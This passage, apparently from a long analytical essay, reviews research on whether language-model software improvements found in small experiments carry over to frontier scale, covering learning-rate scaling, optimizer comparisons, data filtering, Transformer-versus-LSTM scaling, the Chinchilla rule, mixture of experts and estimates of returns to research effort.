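where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is a constant. Ten times the text therefore roughly halves the best rate. So does ten times the compute if the developer follows the Chinchilla rule and multiplies both N and D by about 3.2.

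To see whether a formula for the best learning rate could replace long tests, researchers fitted one to a 50-million-parameter model's results at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens and predicted the best rates for up to 800 billion. The predictions were off by 10 to 15 percent. The best rate for 100 billion tokens would have been off by more than 250 percent if used for the 800-billion-token run. Batch size also shifted the best rate, but in a 1.3-billion-parameter model the effect of training length looked about the same at both batch sizes tested, so a developer could correct for batch size and training length separately.

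They also applied the method to Meta's Llama 1, whose 7-billion-parameter version was trained on a trillion tokens. Extrapolating from training runs of up to 100 billion tokens, they concluded that Meta's learning rate was more than 2.5 times too high. Nobody retrained the model to check. If they are right, even a well-resourced laboratory lost some efficiency because it had no rule for adjusting the learning rate to longer training runs.

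More recent work suggests that muP and a correction for training length can work together. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compares two mixture-of-experts models, one with 5.6 billion parameters (1.8 billion active) and one twice as wide with 20.7 billion (3.8 billion active). With muP, both had nearly the same best learning rate at each training length, and that rate fell slightly as training was extended to 100 billion tokens. The result is encouraging, but the larger run was still far from frontier scale, using about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for Kimi K2.

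### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

A new method has to beat the old one at full scale, and a small test may not show whether it will. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, including Muon. The inventors of several of these had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen's group trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter). In the smaller experiments, they tuned every optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping changes that lowered the loss, until none did. They measured speed-up as compute-equivalent gain over AdamW, counted in training tokens.

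Much of the advantage claimed for other optimizers over AdamW came from poor tuning of AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. The largest speed-up over a well-tuned AdamW fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, after the longest training, Muon averaged 67.0 percent on a set of standard tests and AdamW averaged 67.2 percent. The faster optimizers can also need up to 10 percent more computation per step, which would cancel the remaining gain.

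A curve fitted to 16 of the runs implies that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This forecast is weak evidence, because Wen and colleagues tested nothing above 1.2 billion parameters. It also assumes the Chinchilla amount of text, and Muon's advantage grew when they trained on more. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Muon also performed well at 30 and 72 billion parameters, although those models had a different design. The decline in Muon's advantage up to 1.2 billion parameters is well supported, but it may level off at larger sizes.

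Small results can also mislead for reasons other than scale. Liu and colleagues at Moonshot had measured a gain of about 1.9 for Muon, but Wen's group found a gain of between 1.1 and 1.4 on models of about the same size. Wen's group also warns against judging an optimizer partway through a run, because the ranking of two optimizers can change when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. A complete run of a small model is therefore a better guide than an unfinished run of a large one.

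The settings transferred well to a larger model. Wen's group fitted a formula to the best settings for the smaller models and used it to choose AdamW's settings at 1.2 billion parameters. A full search at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003. Four of AdamW's settings needed to change with scale, compared with only the learning rate for Muon, so switching to Muon might save some retuning work even where it saves little compute.

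### A gain that disappears with compute

Developers usually filter web text before training on it, and the strictest filters discard nearly all of it. The first section's claim that filters stop helping with enough compute comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest kept 2.1 percent, or about 14 million tokens. The researchers then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the same text many times.

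For a model of 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered text remained worse than training on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. A plausible explanation is that the cleanest text helps most when compute is limited, but a large model with plenty of compute eventually learns what it can from the clean text and can still learn something new from the discarded pages.

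Larger models also tolerated deliberately bad data surprisingly well. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. The smallest model did worse no matter how many of these pages they added. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the scrambled pages, possibly because a model can still learn from a scrambled sentence about France and Paris that the two words are related.

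One study, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens, predicts that training on all 240 trillion tokens of its Common Crawl collection could beat training on data selected by one standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and training compute would take almost five years to grow that much at the present rate. The extrapolation is very long, since training the study's largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens would take only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The prediction also assumes that the developer has run short of new text, so it is not a reason to stop filtering today.

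If the forecast is right, research on filter design would lose its value as scale grows, undoing some past progress. A laboratory could see this coming if it tested several model sizes rather than only its smallest, because unfiltered text would overtake filtered text sooner at each larger size.

### Predicting reinforcement learning from its early stages

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a way to predict long reinforcement-learning runs, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They measured its pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

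R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the method approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

Under this formula, a short test can lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Suppose two methods both start at 20 percent, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 percent but takes 6,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the first leads 40 percent to 36 percent. After 60,000, the second leads 56 percent to 49 percent. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. Small batches looked better early on, but larger ones overtook them, and allowing the model to write longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the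 ceiling.

The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with a training recipe assembled from the best existing methods. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results from the rest of the run. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs of the recipe suggested that estimates of the performance ceiling are accurate to about two percentage points.

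The small experiment here is the beginning of the large run, with the same model, so the predictions extend only two or three times further in compute, compared with more than a thousandfold for OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions. A laboratory comparing many methods can still save compute by stopping each run halfway and predicting the rest. However, it needs to do fairly large runs, and some of the methods became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a curve fitted to earlier results might not reveal.

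The formula also does not cover a change of model. In the finished recipe, using 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but improved the larger model's results. A team trying to simplify the recipe might reasonably have removed it based on the smaller model's results.

### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

These studies concern fairly modest improvements. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, studied the largest advances in language models. They divided seven of them into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" advances, which roughly correspond to scale-dependent and scale-independent improvements. They estimated each advance's gain from published results, then tested five on models with about 50 and 110 million parameters.

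| Advance | What it does | Class | Gain estimated from publications | Measured gain, 50 million | Measured gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all tokens in parallel through attention | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Each token draws on only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
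| Multi-query attention | Attention heads share keys and values, which saves memory | Dependent | 1 in training | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encode the distance between tokens | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps values within a steady range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Does the same calculation with less movement of data | Independent | 1, but 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |

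Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, based the essay discussed in the first section on this work. He claimed that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute, and estimated that compute-dependent advances made up "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. If so, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find the advances that matter most, however many researchers it had.

The 99 percent figure depends on how one calculates shares of gains that multiply. The table's compute-dependent estimates multiply to between 670 and 3,900, while rotary embeddings and layer normalisation multiply to 2.8. Counted in doublings, which is how r measures progress, the compute-dependent share is still between 86 and 89 percent. The Transformer alone accounts for four or five doublings.

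The small tests add little support. The two model sizes differ by only about a factor of two, and training stopped after 50,000 steps, although a model of the larger size needs about 600,000 to converge. The published numbers are also inconsistent. At 110 million parameters, both sparse attention and multi-query attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, so by the paper's formula their gains should be at least 1. When Sanderson and colleagues combined all three supposedly compute-independent advances, the gain fell from 3.5 on the smaller model to 1.8 on the larger.

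Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment that the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all began at tiny scale. He put the original experiments at around 10^19 FLOP, which one modern chip can do in an hour or so and which is about seven orders of magnitude less compute than a frontier run. The ideas probably first showed promise in even smaller runs. In his view, the main question is whether researchers can use mostly small experiments to find improvements that work at large scale. He thinks it matters little whether those improvements work equally well at small scale, and a gain that rises predictably with compute would pose no problem.

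Multi-query attention is his clearest example. The small tests measured its effect on training loss, but its purpose is to reduce the memory and time needed to run models. If 64 attention heads share one set of keys and values, the memory for past tokens shrinks 64-fold. Anyone can calculate this without training a model, and can also predict that the saving will matter more with longer inputs. In the original 2019 experiments, multi-query attention already cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

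Greenblatt is right about where the ideas came from, and the estimates in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* support him. The paper's estimated gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer comes from translation models that took between 3 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The gain was already very large at that size, though older networks may do better at even smaller sizes. The paper also accepts that researchers often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that these advances needed large compute to develop.

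Josephson's argument about validation is stronger. He argues that what leading laboratories call a small experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of chips. A hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a week could do roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a tiny fraction of Grok 4's training compute but a couple of thousand times Greenblatt's figure. Experiments of that size might show which ideas will scale, with no need for a frontier run. Most academics still could not run them, and Greenblatt agrees that the versions of these advances in current models probably depended partly on larger experiments.

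Neither of them has good evidence on predictability. The Transformer and mixture of experts are famous because they worked. Measuring how well small experiments predict success also requires data on ideas that looked just as promising and then failed, which laboratories rarely publish. Paino's remark about GPT-4.5 suggests that there are many. Greenblatt acknowledges that large single advances are probably easier to spot than typical ones, and that today's unpublished methods may be less predictable. The optimizer study is a fairer sample because it includes ten challengers, not just the winners. Its experiments on small models correctly showed that Muon and its relatives beat AdamW, but the advantage fell from 40 percent in the smallest models to 10 percent at 1.2 billion parameters.

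Another participant in the discussion raised the possibility that growth in scale produces much of the measured progress, so that returns would diminish much more steeply at fixed compute. Better prediction would not solve that problem. If small experiments proved that a method has a gain of 2 at 10^25 FLOP and 4 at 10^27, a developer who has only 10^25 FLOP would still get a gain of 2. The participant suggested estimating the effect by comparing gains at different scales with the speed at which compute has grown. The size of the effect depends on how many improvements have gains that increase with scale. Gains from optimizers and data filters shrink with scale, so growth in compute has also been eroding some of the measured progress.

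## Improvements that are worth more at larger scale

Some improvements become more valuable as models grow, and a few of these may account for most of the measured software progress. This argument starts from an estimate that language-model software became 22,000 times as efficient in about a decade.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for about 400 models released between 2012 and 2023. About 230 came with everything they needed: the loss on a standard test text, the release date, and the numbers of parameters and training tokens. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens both go further every year:

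loss = A / (N × g^t)^α + B / (D × h^t)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, t is the release date in years, and g and h are the yearly improvements in how efficiently models use parameters and data. The other letters are constants. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so software efficiency grows by a factor of g × h a year. In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

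At roughly that rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over that period, so even on this estimate compute contributed more than software. (Later papers often attach the 22,000 figure to 2012–2023, the span of the whole dataset.) Ho and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation. They observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that recent innovations might do little for small models. Their formula cannot represent an effect that varies with model size, because g and h depend only on the date. Versions in which the exponents changed over time fitted nearly as well, so the data do not show whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, also had too few models at different scales to test this.

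The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods use more data, the formula attributes some of the gains from software to data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates progress if those developers need less data and so use less.

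Some evidence supports the overestimate, which could be large. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold software fixed, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. In their fit, the data term of the loss also falls by about 3.5 percent a year. To match one year's fall, a developer would need 2.5 times as much data if the exponent were 0.04, but only 10 percent more if it were 0.37. From this first-pass reasoning, Whitfill estimates that the growth rate is overstated about ninefold. At one-ninth of the growth rate, a 22,000-fold gain would become a threefold one.

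A correction that large is hard to believe, since the Transformer alone probably gained more than that, and Whitfill says the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look alike. Still, one of the original authors accepts in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection is potentially "devastating".

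### Improvements tested one at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses which software to run with how much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured the compute-equivalent gain of the newer one.

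The gains were small. Normalising values before each layer instead of after it gave a 1.87x gain, switching from plain gradient descent to the AdamW optimizer gave 1.67x, and replacing the original position embeddings with rotary ones gave 1.44x. A newer activation function gave 1.17x, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference.

The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains predict. Multiplying them, including the one from the Transformer itself, predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the networks it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four later refinements of the Transformer, multiplication predicts 3.55 and the fitted curves gave 1.33, although a comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7. A likely reason is that the parts of a modern recipe depend on one another, so removing one from a modern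 model does more harm than lacking it did in an older model.

For improvements they could not test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies, which were factors of about 2 for mixture of experts, up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Combined with the improvements they tested, these give a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

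### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The experiments above used very little compute, so the missing factor could come from improvements that help more at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. LSTMs were the standard language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly.

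Every family's loss followed a power law once the researchers subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can get below. For the LSTM, the remaining loss was 39.7 × C^−0.067, where C is training compute. For a Transformer with components from around 2017, it was 74.9 × C^−0.089, which falls faster as compute increases.

The growing gain follows from the difference in exponents. Suppose the old method's loss is A × C^−a and the new method's is B × C^−b. They reach the same loss when

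A × C_old^−a = B × C_new^−b

Solving for C_old and dividing by C_new gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C_old / C_new = (A/B)^(1/a) × C_new^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain rises with compute. Here b/a − 1 is about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.1. The table applies the formula to the two fitted curves.

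| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

The gain rises almost a hundredfold from top to bottom although the software in every row is the same.

The refinements made since 2017 changed the slope much less, raising the exponent from 0.089 to 0.093 in a fully modern Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues treat the resulting gain as constant across scales. If the small difference in exponents is taken literally, though, the gain would nearly double between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

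### From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule

The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text also became more valuable with scale, but for a different reason. It corrected a mistake that cost almost nothing on small models. Under the older rule from Kaplan's group, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Gundlach and colleagues take the Chinchilla formula for loss as correct and calculate how much compute a developer who follows the older rule would waste. Their equations give these values:

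| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the older rule | Tokens under the older rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million | 6 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4 |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46 |

At 10^19 FLOP, the older rule is almost exactly right. Later studies traced the original mistake partly to the small models Kaplan's group used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because it made little difference before then and finding it required many large training runs.

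The last row greatly overstates how much compute developers actually wasted, since nobody trained a model with so few tokens per parameter. Google's PaLM, which probably predates the newer rule, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model with those parameter and token counts, the same equations give a gain of about 3.6, compared with 26 if developers had followed the older rule exactly. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.75 for models of GPT-2's size and 4 for models of PaLM's. The roughly tenfold gain at the frontier given in the first section therefore depends on how closely developers would have followed the older rule.

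### The 3,360-fold total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023. (The largest runs that year used far more.)

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the older compute rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Older rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
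| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the doublings. Growth in scale produced only part of that 88 percent, because the Transformer was already better than the LSTM on very small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total software progress at about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. The growth in compute from there to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP accounts for the remaining factor of about 170, or nearly two-thirds of the doublings.

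The total is much less certain than the 88 percent. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves still passing through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. It has also changed between versions of the paper, and the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the ICML website still gives 6,930. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all of these cases.

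The total of 3,360 is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents. Their estimate is fairly close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but this is only weak confirmation because the range is so wide, from 485 to 35,860. If Whitfill is right that Ho and colleagues' figure is much too high, the closeness would be a reason to doubt the new estimate.

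### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer uses the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only adds compute, at the rate of about 4.1-fold a year at which notable models have grown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developer's software would appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. Over five years, that would compound to more than elevenfold apparent progress, even though the software had not changed. Measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain would stay at twofold and the rate of improvement would be zero.

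The same thing can happen without anyone choosing an LSTM for comparison. Analysts usually assume that capability equals software efficiency times compute, so they calculate efficiency by dividing capability by compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the software and T is training compute. Dividing by T gives a measured efficiency of min(A, T), so as long as T is below A, measured efficiency rises exactly as fast as compute, even if nobody improves the software.

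*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time is mostly an effect of this kind, with the one-time switch to Transformers counted repeatedly as models grew. When Ho and colleagues excluded Transformers, their central estimate barely changed, to 8.8 months. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the exclusion removed half the data and left an interval too wide to rule out no progress at all.

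### How far to trust the extrapolation

By the usual rule of thumb, the largest Transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 estimate extends the curves almost five orders of magnitude beyond that. The power laws fit the measured points very closely, but those points cover too short a range to show whether the LSTM's curve bends at larger scales.

For the compute levels of 2017, the extrapolation gives a gain of about 77. An earlier study of translation models, which Ho and colleagues cite, found 61, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 from published translation results. So the extrapolation may be a little high, but it is roughly right at that scale. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for the Transformer is much lower, at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. However, their method allowed the Transformer to lower the loss only by a fixed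 percentage, so it could hardly have detected an advantage that grows with scale.

Poor tuning of the LSTMs is a more serious worry, since badly tuned baselines had inflated the claims for new optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for each type of model and checked that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might narrow the gap.

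Two details of the set-up could have affected the comparison. The tuning runs used about a fortieth as much text as the full runs. If Bjorck and colleagues' formula holds for models this small, the chosen learning rates were about three times too high for the full runs of both kinds of model, and nobody knows which kind this hurt more. The LSTMs also learned from errors over stretches of only 32 tokens, while the Transformers could draw on 128. But 128 tokens is very short by present standards, and longer texts generally favour Transformers, so a more realistic test might have shown a wider gap.

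Evidence from other researchers is mixed. One study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but other studies found that changing the architecture barely affects the scaling exponent. Cunningham and colleagues consider it settled that software progress has brought larger gains at large scales. That seems right for the Chinchilla rule and likely for the Transformer, but experiments on models this small cannot show how large the effect is at the frontier.

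### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much the gain from mixture of experts depends on scale. They give it a constant gain of 2, based on several earlier comparisons, some of which found smaller gains. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found a larger gain over dense models, which rose as a power of training compute and was greater when each token used a smaller share of the experts.

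Their formula predicted that a design activating about 3 percent of its experts would be more than 7 times as compute-efficient as a dense model at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had slightly lower loss and slightly better scores on standard tests, using about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain near that scale. One pair of models cannot show that the gain grows with scale, so the evidence for that comes from the smaller runs.

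Forethought cites this result, along with a study that estimated a gain of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP, to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale-dependence. The two estimates of the gain differ widely, but both rise with compute. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law and leave the exponent alone. Under those conditions, a and b in the formula above would be equal and the gain would not grow.

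Replacing the gain of 2 with 7 would raise the 3,360-fold total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share to 97 percent. That would credit developers in 2023 with a design published in 2025, so the higher figures are a better guide to the years after 2023. The comparison with dense Transformers would also no longer give zero, because a developer who only added compute would appear to make progress by that measure too.

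### Did better data do most of the work?

A rival explanation is that most of the gains come from better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data, because Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and he proposes training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

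An experiment published in September 2026 compared the gains from better training recipes with the gains from better data. The researchers took one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe and the small web collection OpenWebText. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and collection, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because losses on different texts are not comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved scores as much as 12 times the compute would have, and six years of better recipes as much as 3.7 times.

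Changing both together was equivalent to using about 15 times the compute, based on the yearly rate the researchers report. Multiplying the separate gains would predict 44 times, so they overstate the combined gain, as in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues.

These results are compatible with scale playing a large role. Every recipe in the experiment was a Transformer, and the researchers searched for the best split between model size and text for each one. The experiment therefore deliberately left out the two changes that make up 88 percent of Gundlach and colleagues' total. At least for small models, data may well have mattered more than all the later refinements of the Transformer, but not more than the Transformer itself.

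The data gains could also be smaller at the frontier, as the researchers suggest and as one would expect from Mohri and colleagues' results on filtering. The recipes may have been worth more than 3.7, because much of the work on them went into keeping large runs stable and within memory. No measure of efficiency captures that benefit, and a test at 10^19 FLOP doesn't show whether a recipe makes a run at 10^25 possible.

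The two sides also measure different things. Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, while the case for data rests on test scores. A model trained on thousands of mathematics problems may do much better on a mathematics test but no better at predicting an encyclopedia article. Better data could therefore explain much of the improvement that users notice but very little of the 22,000-fold estimate.

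Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data. Only the total comes from actual prices, and the split among the software factors is guesswork. Since both models are small Transformers, the comparison can't measure gains that appear only at larger scale.

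According to Epoch AI's newsletter, data and scale-dependence both matter, but probably neither is enough on its own to explain the measured rates. The newsletter also reports that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That improvement could have come from better data, but not from gains that depend on rising compute.

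## Measured returns to research effort

Suppose software becomes three times as efficient every year while the number of people working on it also triples. Maintaining the same rate of growth then takes three times as many people each year. Economists study this relationship between research effort and growth with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies, and analysts of AI have also used it.

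### The growth model

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the model as

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^−β

Here A is efficiency, I is the research effort at the time (for example, the number of researchers), and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, as in Forethought's model. Ten times as many researchers produce ten times the growth rate if λ = 1, but only four times if λ = 0.6.

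The exponent β determines how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. With β = 0 they never get harder. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve.

Returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. When A doubles, the term A^−β shrinks by a factor of 2^β, so effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r), to keep growth steady. Cumulative effort must grow by the same factor for each doubling of A.

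There is a shortcut for estimating r. If A grows at a constant rate g_A and effort at a constant rate g_I, then I^λ × A^−β must also stay constant. Its two parts have to cancel, so λ × g_I = β × g_A, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

An analyst who knows only the two growth rates can estimate r by dividing one by the other. This matches the earlier definition of r when effort has grown at a constant rate for long enough, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate. When growth is not steady, the result can be very inaccurate, as an estimate for computer chess shows.

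### One estimate from start to finish: the Stockfish chess engine

Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, publish Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, for successive versions. They also publish a rule for how much the rating rises with more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used this rule to convert rating gains into efficiency gains. A gain of ΔE points counts as multiplying efficiency by exp(ΔE/143), so 100 points is about one doubling. By this measure, efficiency grew 55 percent a year.

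The measure of research effort was the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which developers try out changes to Stockfish. That number grew 23 percent a year. Dividing 55 by 23 gives r = 2.4.

They then fitted the full model to 255 measurements of efficiency, allowing for random noise and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The fit gave λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.8, a third of the first estimate.

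The two answers differ because the division assumes that efficiency will keep growing at 55 percent a year. With the fitted values, effort growing at 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. Faster growth fades, but slowly, because both exponents are small. At the average rates, the model implies that the growth rate of efficiency was falling by about 17 percent a year (0.48 × 55 − 0.39 × 23).

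The fitted value has a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out r = 1. The link between the number of tests and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but part of it could arise because people run more tests when the program is improving quickly. The number of tests is also a better proxy for experiment compute than for labour.

### The whole US economy

The best-known use of the model is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth rate of some result divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers once produced growth of 2 percent a year and the same growth now takes 1,000, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

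For the economy as a whole, Bloom's group measured the result of research by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. To count researchers, they added up public and private investment in intellectual property and divided it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which they used as a measure of a highly educated worker's wage.

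Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Over the whole period, productivity rose about 2.5-fold while effort rose roughly 30-fold. If growth had been steady, research productivity would have halved every 13 or 14 years.

Dividing the growth rates gives r = 0.27. Bloom's group assumed λ = 1 and estimated β from the fall in research productivity between an early decade and a late one. They got β = 3.1, or r = 0.32, so each time the country's productivity doubles, it needs eight to nine times as many researchers to maintain the same rate of productivity growth.

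Alexey Guzey and colleagues objected in 2021 that reasonable changes to the measure of research effort alter the findings, especially in the paper's study of computer chips. Bloom's group had acknowledged that research effort is hard to measure. They looked at many more cases than they published, and dropped those in which they could not match the research to the result. For example, they dropped the price of light because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all lowered it. This selection partly answers the objection for single industries, but the match between research spending and productivity is bound to be loose for a whole economy.

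Another problem, raised by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu in 2023, is that the people best suited to research may enter it first, so later recruits are less productive. Dividing spending by wages may not correct for this. If they are right, effective research effort grew more slowly than 5.15 percent a year, and r is higher than 0.32. But only a very large correction would change the conclusion. If effective effort had grown 3 percent a year, r would be 0.47, and it would reach 1 only if effective effort had grown no faster than productivity.

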